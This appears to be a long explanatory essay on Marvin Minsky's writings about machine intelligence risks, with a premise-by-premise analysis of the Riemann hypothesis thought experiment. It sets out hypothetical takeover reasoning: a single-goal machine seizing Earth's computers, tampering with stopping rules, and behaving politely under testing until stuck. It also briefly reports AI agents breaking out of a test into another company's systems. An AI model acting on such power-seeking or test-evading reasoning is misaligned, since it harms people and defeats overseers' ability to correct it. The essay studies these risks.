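# Marvin Minsky on the risks of machine intelligence, and the Riemann hypothesis thought experiment

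## Minsky's written warnings about machines that pursue our goals

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American mathematician and computer scientist, and one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI). He studied mathematics at Harvard and Princeton, and in 1951 he built SNARC, the first neural network simulator according to MIT's page *Marvin Minsky*. He joined the MIT faculty in 1958, and a year later he and John McCarthy started the group that became the university's AI laboratory. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, in 1969. He also advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a ship's computer called HAL turns against its crew.

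Minsky's warnings about intelligent machines usually take up a few sentences in an essay about something else. Three terms help explain them. A *final goal* is what a system pursues for its own sake. A *subgoal*, also called an instrumental goal, is what it pursues only because doing so helps it reach another goal. Suppose one neighbour wants to open a bakery and another wants to sail round the world. Their final goals are different, but both will try to save money and stay healthy. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that systems with very different final goals, whether people or machines, tend to share some subgoals, such as gaining resources and staying in operation.

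In the best known warning attributed to Minsky, which applies this thesis to mathematics, a machine asked to settle the *Riemann hypothesis* takes over resources to build more computers. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that only 1 and themselves divide. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many lie below any given number. For one million it gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured where a function called the zeta function equals zero, and the locations of those zeros determine how large the estimate's error can be. If his conjecture is true, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which means that the primes are spread very evenly. The thought experiment comes from other people's reports, and the warnings that Minsky wrote himself explain the danger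 differently.

### From 1966 to the HAL scenario

In September 1966 Minsky published an article called "Artificial Intelligence" in *Scientific American*. He argued that a program with a model of its own workings could apply its problem-solving power to improving itself. The programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, but once that changed, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". Fifty years later, Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprinted a passage in which he left open whether people could keep some sort of control of such machines, "assuming that we would want to". A longer quotation in the essay *The Mind of the Machine* includes his reason for expecting superior machines. He thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop".

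Minsky makes the remark about control in passing and doesn't explain how people might lose it. Ten years later he had a fictional example. In a draft paper he circulated in 1976 for a study of the future, he discussed dangers from science fiction and wrote that he was "inclined to fear most the HAL scenario", named after the computer in Kubrick's film.

McCarthy, by then at Stanford, sent Minsky friendly but rather severe comments in September of that year. He first objected that the paper did not support many of its opinions with enough argument. Later in the comments, he complained that Minsky had underestimated how much the needs of a story distort what science fiction writers imagine about robots. A story needs a conflict between roughly equal opponents, with a great deal at stake, in which one person's effort decides the outcome. The author must also keep some idea from the characters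 until the climax, often one that would occur to most people years before the situation arose.

This is a good reason to distrust novels as forecasts, but not to think that the machines will be safe, since a danger that makes a good plot can also be real. McCarthy knew this. He wrote that he expected dangers and problems, though different ones from those in science fiction, and went on to say how people might manage them.

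McCarthy began by separating programs that only give advice from programs with the power to act. He thought nobody should give a poorly understood program the power to act where its actions could lead to disaster. He also thought it important to distinguish between using an advisory program as a source of ideas and trusting its advice. On this view, the mistake with HAL was putting it in charge of a spaceship, which happened before the voyage began.

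McCarthy's other argument was about motives. As far as he could see, people do not usually have one overall goal that governs all their subgoals. A goal may start as something like a metaphor, because it resembles whatever once satisfied hunger or won approval. People then pursue it independently of its origins, and even in opposition to them. They also revise their plans for the next five years when they are tired. These motives evolved under conditions quite unlike those of civilisation. McCarthy concluded that it would be both difficult and inappropriate to build programs with motives like ours. Obedience seemed to him both attainable and appropriate, along with a requirement that the program fully inform its user of the consequences of every course of action it was considering.

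He also told Minsky that the draft did not provide the discussion of AI's problems and promises announced in its first sentence. He said that recounting the opinions of science fiction writers was inadequate, and that Minsky should either say more or change the introduction.

The draft probably became Minsky's chapter "Computer science and the representation of knowledge" in *The Computer Age* (1979), a book edited by Dertouzos and Moses about the next twenty years of computing. The evidence is circumstantial, but the chapter's title closely matches McCarthy's description of the draft as having two main sections, one on the history of ideas in AI and one on the representation of knowledge. Minsky's fullest written answer to the challenge to say more came several years later, again in connection with science fiction.

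### The afterword to *True Names*

Vinge's *True Names* (1981) is about computer vandals who meet in a simulated world and hide their legal names from one another. Government agents catch one of them, Roger Pollack, and force him to hunt for the Mailman, a far more dangerous figure who has been quietly rewriting the software that runs the state. Minsky wrote an afterword for a new edition, which Bluejay Books printed in November 1984. He wrote the essay in 1983, according to *StillTrueNames*, a short web note on the book. The copy on MIT's server, titled *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, is a revision dated 1 October 1984.

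Most of the afterword is about how people cope with things they do not understand. Minsky says they use symbols. If an architect invented a new way of getting from one place to another, so strange that no visitor would recognise it as a door, everybody would still know what to do if it had a knob at waist height or a sign reading "EXIT". People could learn from the decoration how to use the thing, but not how it works. Such symbols are "only partial truths", because they leave out whatever details seem to matter least for the purpose at hand.

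Minsky expected programming to go the same way. Programmers had to spell out procedures in formal languages, and he thought this would soon end. Instead, people would express their intentions through gestures, examples, or any other way they ordinarily communicate, and "immense, intelligent, intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He plainly looked forward to this, since users care about what a program does and hardly ever about how. He then listed three risks. The printed version starts with self-deception, but in the revision he moved the choice of means ahead of it, which makes the argument easier to follow.

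Minsky writes that it is always dangerous to give up the responsibility of understanding how our wishes will be realised and leave the choice of means to a servant, whether or not we program that servant. The greater the range of methods we leave open, the more we expose ourselves to accidents. We may not learn that the servant misinterpreted our goals until it is too late to turn back. His examples are Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

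The range of methods matters because an instruction mentions the result somebody wants and leaves out nearly everything else that person cares about. Jacobs's couple did not think to add that their son should live, because none of the ways of getting money that they had in mind would have killed him. If a servant knows only two or three ways of doing a job, such omissions seldom do any harm, because the master has seen them all and would have ruled out the bad ones. A servant with thousands of methods may well choose one that fits the words of the instruction but violates something the master cares about and did not mention. This can happen without malice, though Minsky allows for malice too. The wide choice of methods is also what makes the servant useful, and a user who insists on approving each step has gone back to writing procedures.

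McCarthy's full picture of the consequences would certainly help, but the consequences of a complicated plan are complicated too, so any picture a person can take in has to be a summary. A summary leaves out details, just as the sign on the strange door does, and somebody has to decide which details matter least. If the program decides, the user is trusting it with the same judgement that was in doubt.

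### Why nobody can simply tell the machine what they want

The risk of self-deception is the most original of the three. Minsky says we are always tempted to believe that we know what we want and merely can't express it clearly enough, which he thinks is usually false. This belief assumes that the mind contains an inner self with "pure and unmixed wishes, intentions, and goals", and that the only problem is communication between that self and the outside world. Minsky calls this picture pre-Freudian and says we like it because it excuses our ambivalence.

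His reasons come from the theory he was then developing into a book, *The Society of Mind*. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, summarises the theory as saying that thousands of specialised subsystems carry out the brain's functions. In the afterword printed with Vinge's story, Minsky suspects that the skull holds perhaps as many as a hundred kinds of computer, accumulated over four hundred million years of evolution. Each has its own way of representing things. They mostly cannot understand one another, so they use symbols to activate one another.

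On this theory, consciousness is the part of the mind that specialises in using the other parts, and it knows very little about how they operate. Minsky gives the example of a person turning a corner while walking. The walker tips slightly, begins to fall toward the inside of the turn, and catches the fall on the next step, using hundreds of muscles, bones and joints. The conscious mind contributes only something like "go that way". He believes thinking works in much the same way. People who have just solved a hard problem can report only that the answer occurred to them.

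If Minsky is right about this, the self-deception follows fairly directly. Many parts of a mind produce its wants, and those parts serve different purposes. The conscious part that talks to the computer is unaware of most of them. It works with simplified symbols, and a statement such as "what I want is X" is one of those symbols. So a better language for expressing intentions will convey the statement faithfully, but the statement may still be a poor guide to what the person would be glad to have.

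The argument has a gap, however, because a mind with many parts could still have clear wishes, just as a company with many departments can place a clear order. Minsky says that a mind must have some kind of administration to avoid anarchy, perhaps a rough hierarchy in which the higher levels look after longer-range plans and goals. This administration might settle conflicts before the person speaks. To rule this out, Minsky needs evidence about how people behave, but he has only the familiar observation that they are often ambivalent and often act on motives they do not suspect. That observation supports the conclusion that people are sometimes wrong about what they want and should not assume their instructions are sound merely because they are sincere, but it does not show that people never have a clear wish to convey.

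In 1976, McCarthy had also observed that human goals become detached from their origins and change with a person's state. He took this as a reason not to copy human motives into machines. Minsky's point is that even if an obedient machine lacks these motives, the person giving it orders still has them and may want conflicting things.

### Programs that make themselves more powerful

Minsky calls the last risk the ultimate one. It arises when "we greedy, lazy, master-minds" design goal-achieving programs that use learning and "self-evolution" to increase their own capabilities. He thinks we will be tempted to build them both to gain power and out of laziness, because they would spare us the effort of working out our own desires. If a genie offered you three wishes, he asks, would you not begin by asking it to tell you what you want most? A person who makes that wish lets the genie choose the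 goal as well as how to achieve it. With machines this powerful, Minsky says, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough to make them put their own goals first.

Minsky does not argue for the word "slightest". A possible argument is that a small error in the goal of a weak program is a nuisance that somebody notices and repairs, but if the program keeps growing more capable, the same error has more and more effect and may get harder to repair. This is a reconstruction, and it leaves open how often designers would make such errors and how long they would have to catch them.

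Minsky also does not appeal to instrumental convergence here. The programs he describes grow more powerful because their designers built them to. He does not claim that a machine with a different task would seek power as a subgoal, which is the step on which the Riemann thought experiment depends. The closest he comes in the afterword is his remark that people value knowledge for showing them how to get whatever they are after, even when they decide that they must first gain "yet more and more knowledge". Gaining knowledge is a subgoal that serves almost any final goal, but he applies the idea only to human minds.

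In place of an argument he gives four fictional machines, and they go wrong in different ways.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots have orders to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. Minsky describes their purpose as protecting us from ourselves. They take it so literally that they are willing to tranquillise people permanently, or lobotomise them, for the sake of general happiness. The goal sounds benevolent, and someone chose it deliberately. The story raises a problem for McCarthy's proposal, because the robots' instructions included obedience and this did not save anyone.

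In Minsky's description, the computer in Jones's novel *Colossus* decides on its own to save humanity from an enemy that nobody suspects. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Removing Humans from the AI Loop* describes the machine in the 1970 film adaptation as running amok and ruling humanity. Minsky's description adds that people are unaware of the threat. If a machine acts against a threat that people cannot see, they have no easy way to tell whether it is right, mistaken or using the threat as an excuse. Even a full picture of the consequences would be of little use to them if they could not check it.

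In Minsky's reading, HAL concludes that the crew cannot properly appreciate the mission they have given it. In the printed version, he says more bluntly that the machine considers us inadequate to the mission. HAL can keep the final goal it received and still come to regard the people who supplied it as an obstacle. Of the first three machines, HAL most resembles a case of dangerous subgoals, which may be why it had worried Minsky since the 1970s.

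That leaves the Mailman, which according to Minsky "simply" has motives of its own. This is a strange description, because Vinge's story explains at some length where the Mailman came from. About ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency had tried to automate the protection of computer systems. They wrote a small kernel of code to live inside large systems and gradually grow in power and awareness, regardless of the operators' policies or mistakes. The managers saw the resemblance to Frankenstein and cancelled the project, but somebody carelessly left a copy running. By the time of the story, the government can directly check only the decision software of its older departments, and about thirty percent of that shows tampering.

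The character who works all this out says that the Mailman "was only doing what he had been designed to do", which was to protect the system from everyone, including its owners. Taking over the government's computers was a way to achieve the final goal its programmers had given it, and required no mysterious ambitions. Minsky leaves this out of his gloss, although the plot fits his warning about careless design better than the gloss does. Of his four examples, the Mailman as Vinge wrote it is also the closest to the machine in the Riemann story.

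## The Riemann hypothesis thought experiment, premise by premise

A program that guards computer networks, like the Mailman, has an obvious use for control over them, but it is harder to see why a program that does mathematics would take over anything. The usual source for the Riemann story is one sentence in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who write that Minsky "once suggested" that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might seize all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. The textbook was in use at 1,200 universities, according to *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

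### Where the story comes from

Russell and Norvig say only that Minsky "once suggested" it and give no date, occasion or reference, although they give dates for the other writers they discuss nearby. No text or recording of Minsky telling the story has been found. The textbook may not be the earliest written source, since Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, had discussed a version by 2001.

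Some references attribute the sentence to the textbook's second edition, published in 2003. The familiar wording cannot be that old, because its first word, "Similarly", links it to a remark about a paper from 2008. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a blog post from 2011, quotes it from the third edition, published in 2009. Russell and Norvig revised that part of the book between the two editions. For example, they replaced the loss of privacy with the misuse of AI in their list of AI's risks. They may have told Minsky's story more briefly in 2003, but that would not show when Minsky told it.

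They conclude that a program needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself, even if its owner only wants it to play chess or prove theorems. They make this point while discussing systems whose learning leads to behaviour nobody intended. The Riemann machine is an odd example, since it still pursues its original purpose. It fits better with another risk they describe, giving a machine the wrong objective, which they illustrate with a machine that minimises human suffering by killing everyone. Learning could explain how a theorem prover became capable of seizing a planet, but it would do so because of the goal it had from the start.

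In the opening chapter of the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Russell and Norvig make the point with a chess machine instead of Minsky's example. They imagine that the machine can act beyond the board, so it might blackmail its opponent or hijack extra computing power. They say this behaviour follows logically from making victory the machine's sole objective.

The best evidence that Minsky reasoned this way comes from a historical note in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler (2015). Drexler recalls that around 1990, when Minsky was chairing his doctoral committee, the two discussed hierarchies of goals. Minsky remarked that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that a machine trying to play perfect chess might have the subgoal of converting the universe's resources into computers.

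The remark about the infant shows that a subgoal can be far bigger than the goal it serves, since learning a language takes years and getting a drink takes a minute. Perfect chess is a more extreme example. The game is finite, so in principle a computer could work out the best move in every position, but there are more than 10^44 legal positions. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need over a hundred million times the present age of the universe to finish.

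Drexler wrote this down some twenty-five years after the conversation, and he paraphrases. But he took part in the conversation and says it sharpened his understanding of the problem, so he had reason to remember it. His note makes it likely that Minsky had the general idea by about 1990. It is unclear whether Minsky also told a version about the Riemann hypothesis or somebody changed the example in retelling it.

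### The argument in numbers

Neither the textbook nor Drexler's note contains a step-by-step argument, but it is easy to reconstruct one:

1. The machine has one final goal, which is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and it gives no weight to anything else.
2. More computing makes success likelier.
3. The machine is able to take resources from other people.
4. Nothing in the goal tells it to stop.

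If the machine always does whatever best serves its goal, it will take the resources.

The argument depends heavily on the premise that harm to people counts for nothing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. Suppose the machine has a 0.90 chance of success on the computers its owners gave it, and a 0.99 chance if it seizes more. If harm to people counts for nothing, it seizes more, because 0.99 is greater than 0.90. If the harm instead subtracts *h* on the same scale, seizing more is worth 0.99 − *h*, which is better than 0.90 only if *h* is below 0.09.

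The risk of failure could also restrain the machine. Suppose it still ignores harm, but if it tries to seize anything, people have a chance *q* of stopping it and making it fail. Seizure is then worth 0.99 × (1 − *q*), which exceeds 0.90 only if *q* is below about 9%.

On these figures, a machine that had to choose once, at the beginning, would leave everyone's computers alone if it counted the harm as even a tenth as bad as failing to settle the hypothesis. But the machine could instead try its own computers first. Nine times out of ten it would succeed, and nobody would lose anything. If it failed, and seizing more computers would rescue nine out of ten such failures, seizure would offer a 0.9 chance of success and giving up would offer none. The machine would then hold back only if it counted the harm as more than 0.9 times as bad as failing. If it ignored harm, it would go ahead even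 at a 99% risk that people would stop it, because it would have nothing left to lose.

So a small concern for people restrains a machine that expects to succeed anyway, but may not restrain one that is stuck. A machine could get stuck on a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have tried and failed to settle for more than a century and a half.

### A machine that weighs nothing else

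Designers could avoid building a machine with only one thing to weigh by adding a large penalty for harm, but they would still have to decide what counts as harm. A penalty for injuring people might not cover taking over a university's computers, or using so much electricity that a city's factories have to close. This is the difficulty with instructions that Minsky described in his afterword to *True Names*.

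It is also strange that Minsky's story features a single-minded machine. A machine built along the lines of *The Society of Mind* would have many parts with different purposes, and some might counteract the others. The others might still prevail, so this is a reason to doubt that the machine would be single-minded, but not much of a guarantee against it.

In the 2020 edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig propose building machines that pursue human objectives but are uncertain exactly what those objectives are, instead of writing a longer list of penalties. Such a machine has a reason to be cautious, ask permission and learn from what people do. They also describe a mathematical result showing that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective.

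In the numerical example, suppose the machine thinks there is a 10% chance that people would mind the seizure as much as they would mind losing the proof. The expected harm is then 0.10, which just outweighs the gain of 0.09. After a failed attempt, the gain is 0.9, and the same doubt is no longer enough to outweigh it. People are still protected at that point because the machine can, with almost no effort, ask them whether the seizure would be a mistake.

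This improves on a fixed goal as long as the machine remains uncertain and people can give it a sensible answer. Russell and Norvig admit that the second condition may fail, because people may not have consistent preferences, individually or as a group. Minsky made a similar point in 1984 about people who believe they know what they want.

### Whether more computers would help

Hard mathematical problems often require a new idea, and adding computers may not produce one. The Riemann hypothesis is an example. A computer can calculate zeros of the zeta function and confirm that each lies where Riemann said it would, but there are infinitely many relevant zeros, so checking them individually cannot prove the hypothesis. A single zero in the wrong place would have refuted it. Since the hypothesis is true, as the AI-assisted proof of November 2026 showed, a machine that used the entire planet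 to search for such a zero would never have found one.

A more sensible machine would use the computers to think. It could run a thousand copies of itself and have each try a different approach, so more computing power would mean more attempts at finding an idea. But the copies might all get stuck in the same place, and then the thousandth would add very little.

But for a machine that ignores harm, seizing the computers would still be the better choice even if it only raised the chances of success from 0.90 to 0.901, provided nobody could stop it. The objection has more force against a machine that gives some weight to people, since even a small harm to them would outweigh such a small gain. It has hardly any force against the version that Drexler remembers, because a lack of computing power is what prevents anyone from working out perfect chess by checking every position.

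### Whether the machine could take them

A program that can only print proofs cannot seize a planet. To seize one, a program would have to break into other computers, get people to work for it, and overcome or avoid everyone who tried to stop it. This probably requires a *superintelligence*, a machine far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Taking over some computers is much easier, as AI agents showed in July 2026 when they broke out of a test and into another company's systems.

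Even a very capable machine might prefer renting computers to seizing them. Suppose that renting would raise its chance of success to 0.98 and seizure would add only another 0.01. A risk of slightly over 1% that people would stop the machine and make it fail would then be enough to deter it from seizing them. Renting becomes less attractive as the machine gets more powerful, because people are less likely to be able to stop it. It also becomes less attractive as the machine needs more computers than anyone is willing to rent out.

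Drexler questions whether a superhuman theorem prover would have to be this kind of machine. His report describes two ways AI might develop. In the dangerous one, a system improves itself without guidance, acquires broad knowledge of the world, and develops long-range goals and global plans. In the other, developers build specialised problem-solvers that work on a given problem with assigned resources and finish by delivering an answer.

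For the safer path, Drexler proposes a kind of compression based on minimum description length (MDL). Developers would have one AI system rewrite another to be as small as possible while keeping its ability to learn anything it needed to. The smaller system would lose its vocabulary, for example, because words take up a lot of room and are easy to relearn. It would have to be taught them again, because nothing in logic favours Chinese over Klingon. Drexler expects compression to remove detailed plans for acting in the world too, since they also depend on particular facts. The developers would then teach each copy only what its job required, and could return it to an earlier saved state after every task.

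A theorem prover, one of his examples, may be the easiest case because it needs a great deal of mathematics and almost no knowledge of geography, politics or where people keep their computers. If the method worked, the prover would have no lasting goal outside the problem and no information about anything to seize. This would remove both the motive and the means in Minsky's story without anyone writing down what people value.

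Drexler acknowledges that it can be extremely hard to judge what a system might infer from informal knowledge of the world, and that people could assemble a dangerous system from safe components. Commercial incentives also work against his proposal, because customers like systems that can do many things. Developers now train general-purpose models on enormous amounts of human writing, so a prover made from one of those models would have been trained on information about data centres. Drexler's proposal shows that a machine could be brilliant at mathematics without resembling the one in the story, but developers would have to choose to build it that way.

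Drexler says he outlined strategies for managing untrustworthy AI systems to Minsky around the time of their conversation about chess. Minsky suggested that he write them up, but in Drexler's words, "procrastination ensued".

### A task with an end

The Riemann machine often appears beside the *paperclip maximizer*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because it has no other goal. The paperclip machine uses matter as raw material and can always make another paperclip, whereas the Riemann machine needs matter only as a means to one proof and is apparently finished once it has that proof.

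Bostrom replies that a machine may never be certain it has finished even a modest goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises the case of a machine that has to make just ten paperclips. After it has apparently made them, it can always become a little more certain that there are ten, and if it values nothing else, it has no reason to do anything but check. Bostrom calls the result infrastructure profusion, meaning that the machine diverts most resources into infrastructure at people's expense. A theorem prover could likewise be uncertain whether its proof contained a mistake or its memory of checking the proof was false.

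Suppose the machine is 99.99% sure of its proof and could become 99.999% sure by using every computer on Earth to check for errors and correct them. Its confidence would rise by only 0.00009, but if nothing counts against doing this, the machine will go ahead. Threatening to switch it off may not help much either, because it would keep the proof it already had.

A designer might tell the machine to stop once it is sure enough. *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a short post, considers a goal of reaching some probability of success below 1 and points out an apparent regress: the machine might never be certain that it had reached that probability. But the designer can avoid this by making the program halt when the machine's own estimate passes 99.99%, which doesn't require certainty about anything. A small penalty for the computing the machine uses would also work, since any penalty above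 0.00009 would outweigh the benefit of extra checking.

Endless checking therefore looks like one of the easier parts of the problem to fix, at least while the machine cannot tamper with its estimate or its stopping rule. The more serious difficulty is that the machine in Minsky's story takes over the planet to find the proof, so stopping afterwards would not prevent the takeover. If no proof exists, the machine might not stop at all, and when the story began to circulate, nobody knew whether one existed.

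### From one machine to machines in general

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro makes the general case for instrumental convergence. Besides gaining resources and staying in operation, he includes preserving one's goals and improving one's abilities as subgoals. He defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something specifically counteracts it. In the numerical example, the things that restrain the machine include a penalty for harm, the risk of failure and a cheaper way to get computers. Designers have to make sure that at least one of these is present and strong enough.

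In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and co-authors later proved that in certain mathematical environments, keeping more options open is optimal for most possible goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow argues that even if a machine's desires are random, rationality favours only some of the usual subgoals, and that this gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

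They disagree about what most goals would lead a machine to do. Designers don't pick goals at random, however, and Minsky's story needs only one machine whose goal makes computing useful and takes no account of people. If Gallow is right, that machine is still dangerous, but we can infer less from it about other machines.

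## Why Minsky welcomed machines that surpass people

Minsky had made much of the case for worry himself, but he still wanted the machines. In *Marvin L. Minsky (1927–2016)*, his MIT colleague Winston (2016) remembers him as a champion of the idea that computers would someday think as we do and surpass us. Minsky explained most fully why this would be welcome in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (Minsky, 1994), a *Scientific American* essay published ten years after his afterword to *True Names*. The essay starts with human death and turns only gradually to robots.

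### Bodies and brains that run out

Minsky cites an estimate by the medical researcher Roy Walford that average life spans had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75. But hardly anyone lived past 115, in Rome or since. Medicine had helped more people get near the limit without moving it. Minsky attributes the limit to evolution. Genes spread through descendants, so natural selection does little to favor genes that keep adults alive once their young can cope without them. One of his examples is a Mediterranean octopus that stops eating after it spawns and starves to death. With a certain gland removed, it keeps eating and lives twice as long.

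Curing diseases one at a time would not overcome this, because cells also make random mistakes in thousands of chemical processes. To repair the damage on a large scale, a body would need a catalogue of which cells belong where. Computers keep spare copies of their critical programs and check them, but Minsky says no animal has evolved a similar system. He presumes this is because a species that corrected all its errors would stop mutating and be unable to adapt. That explanation is weak, because descendants inherit mutations only from the cells that make sperm and eggs, and an animal could repair its skin and muscles without touching those cells. His point that bodies wear out doesn't depend on this explanation.

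Minsky suspects that our brains reach their limits before our bodies do. Most of his evidence is impressionistic. He says that Einstein was not obviously a better scientist than Archimedes, and that the best prodigies learn no more than twice as fast as other people. His one calculation uses work by Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, who reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and later took memory tests. Nobody could learn and retain more than about 2 bits per second for long (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question).

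Minsky supposes that someone learns two bits a second for twelve hours a day for a hundred years. That person would learn 86,400 bits a day and about 31.5 million a year. The total is 3.15 billion bits, or 394 megabytes. Minsky says "about three billion" and correctly adds that it would fit on a compact disc. He puts Shakespeare's complete works at 130 million bits and says they would take at least four years to memorise. His bit count looks too high. The works run to about five million characters, or forty million bits at the usual eight bits a character, so memorising them should take a little over a year.

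Minsky concedes that the experiments do not much resemble real life, and that nobody has a well-founded estimate of how much information it takes to paint or ski. The true figure could be far higher. But even if it were a hundred times higher, a lifetime's learning would come to about 39 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card.

### Replacement parts and faster minds

Minsky proposes replacing any organ that fails. He calls hearts "merely clever pumps" and expects engineers to find replacements for the other organs too. The brain is harder, because a person who swapped brains would lose the knowledge and processes that make up their identity. So he proposes changing it gradually. Surgeons might replace worn-out regions with new tissue, which the rest of the brain would retrain. Researchers might then add new abilities through millions of electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle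 of nerves that joins the brain's two halves. Eventually they would find ways to replace every part, and in doing this, he says, "we'll be making ourselves into machines".

The copies would not have to be perfect. Minsky argues that each system in a living body has evolved to ignore most of what happens inside the smaller systems it depends on. A replacement part therefore needs to reproduce only the effects that other systems rely on.

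Minsky relies on nanotechnology for the manufacturing. This was Drexler's field, the attempt to build things by placing individual atoms. A million construction machines, each making a thousand parts a second, could produce a trillion parts in about 17 minutes. Minsky elsewhere says a brain has around a hundred trillion synapses, and making that many parts would take the same machines 28 hours. He also imagines an assembler that copies itself once a week. If every copy did the same, there would be a billion of them after thirty weeks.

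Here Minsky briefly echoes his 1984 warnings. He says that wealth will be easy to get but hard to control, and that we must always take care with things that might reproduce themselves, including ourselves. A billion assemblers that double every week would soon compete with people for matter and energy, whatever they were built to make. But he does not pursue the point.

Minsky thought that once engineers could build brains, they could design ones that work a million times faster than ours, because events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than those in brain cells. To such a mind, half a minute would seem as long as a year, and an hour as long as a human life. If its learning sped up by the same factor, it could acquire Landauer's 394 megabytes in about 26 minutes.

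Many philosophers would object that such a machine would lack consciousness or some other essential ingredient. Minsky dismisses this objection, saying that their proofs all assume what they set out to prove, "some magical spark that has no detectable properties". In his view, human thought is flexible because the brain represents the same thing in several ways and can switch to another when one fails. Other parts of the brain monitor for failures and try to correct them, and he holds that a machine that worked this way would also think.

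This may answer people who doubt that machines could be intelligent, but not those who accept that they could and ask whether machines that inherited the Earth would be conscious and able to enjoy it. Minsky thinks that question isn't about anything real. If he is wrong, a world full of brilliant machines might have no conscious beings in it.

### Whether they would be our children

Minsky asks whether machines will replace us, and replies that it makes little sense to think in terms of "us" and "them". He prefers the view of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who suggested thinking of future intelligent machines as our *mind children*, or humanity's descendants. Minsky ends the essay by asking whether robots will inherit the Earth, and answers, "Yes, but they will be our children."

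Minsky treats two kinds of descendant as if they were the same. A woman who replaces her brain piece by piece, with each new piece doing what the old one did, keeps her memories and attachments. She has a good claim to be the same person and no reason to think of the result as a rival. A mind that engineers design from scratch has no such connection with anyone, and it will care about the things people care about only if its makers manage to give it that concern. Most of the essay is about people who rebuild themselves, which makes its conclusion seem safer than it is for machines that people build.

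It is not much comfort that people made the machines that surpass them, because a paperclip maximizer would also be a human product. Parents can be glad that their children will outlive them because the children usually carry on something the parents value, even if they reject much else. Thinking of the machines as our children is comforting in this way only if they also keep something we value.

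Human parents get much of this without trying, because a baby arrives with human emotions and grows up among people. With a machine, somebody has to work out what it should care about, and Minsky's afterword suggests that this would be difficult. He had warned there that a slight accident of design could lead a self-improving machine to put its own goals first. He had also argued that people are usually wrong when they think they know what they want. Designers who misunderstand their own wishes could pass the misunderstanding on to their mind children, even if they made no technical mistake.

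Minsky does not discuss this objection, but the section of his essay called "The Failures of Ethics" suggests he would probably have said that it gives too much weight to the values people happen to have now. He thinks no popular ethical system, religious or humanist, has proved able to face even the existing questions about how many people there should be and of what sort. Traditional ethics treats individuals as the only things of value, but he wants to count cultures and sciences too. He is wary of cultures and sciences that "get locked into forms that resist all further growth". By that standard, a successor that preserved our present values exactly would be a disappointment.

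This is a reasonable answer to people who want the future to resemble the present, but it doesn't defend the machine in the Riemann thought experiment, which has one goal and never revises it. By Minsky's own standard, that machine is about the worst successor we could have. Growth is also a value, so he too needs the machines to keep at least one value, and their makers would have to work out how to pass it on.

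Minsky tried his ideas out on several audiences and found that not everybody puts growth first. At least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough, and they asked whether living five hundred years wouldn't be boring. His scientist friends didn't worry about boredom, because they had so many problems they wanted to solve. Scientific American's *The Many Minds of Marvin Minsky (R.I.P.)* calls him a "scientific romantic" who valued the quest for knowledge above knowledge itself. Someone like that can see his own work continuing in a machine that goes on discovering things for millions of years, while a person who cares mainly about family and friends has less reason to.

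Minsky addresses what people owe their successors only indirectly. He says we owe our minds to the lives and deaths of every creature that took part in evolution, and that our job is to see that this work "shall not end up in meaningless waste". The debt is to our ancestors, and we repay it by making sure that something worthwhile comes next. The job evidently includes a kind of upbringing, since new minds need not start with as little knowledge as babies do and somebody must decide what they should know. Minsky asks what that should be, how many minds to make, and who should choose, but he leaves these questions open.

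Minsky's use of the word "job" implies that the inheritance is not certain to turn out well. He is hopeful about an outcome that he thinks people have to bring about. He gives no method for doing so, and a reader who shares all his hopes could still think the job very hard.

### A lot of testing

Near the end of his life, Minsky gave a more practical reason for calm. The Independent's *Professor Marvin Minsky*, an obituary supplied by The Washington Post, reports his remarks, which seem to come from a 2015 interview. Asked whether machines would become more intelligent than people and whether that would be a good thing, Minsky replied that they would certainly become faster. He said there were many stories about how things could go bad, but he saw no way of taking them seriously because he could hardly imagine anyone putting such machines into wide use "without a lot of testing".

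In the same period he said he was disappointed that nobody had built a machine with human-level intelligence. He thought large companies had "aimed right for the top" and wasted everyone's time. He was probably picturing machines that were still a long way off, which patient engineers would reach in small steps, with plenty of chances to check each step. The remark was also only one sentence in an interview, so it would be unfair to treat it as a worked-out theory.

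Testing before use is a sensible approach to most technology. Airlines do not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until test pilots have flown it. With intelligent machines, this approach assumes that a test will reveal how the machine would behave later and that the test itself will do no harm. Minsky had been less confident of the first assumption in the afterword, where he wrote that we might not learn that a servant had misread our goals until it was too late to turn back.

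The Riemann machine shows how a test could miss the danger. If the machine gives a little weight to people's interests, it may try to seize computers only when it is stuck. Testers who gave it problems it could solve would see it behave like a polite, hard-working mathematician. To see the dangerous behavior, they would have to give it a problem it could not solve and computers worth seizing, then rely on their precautions to stop it.

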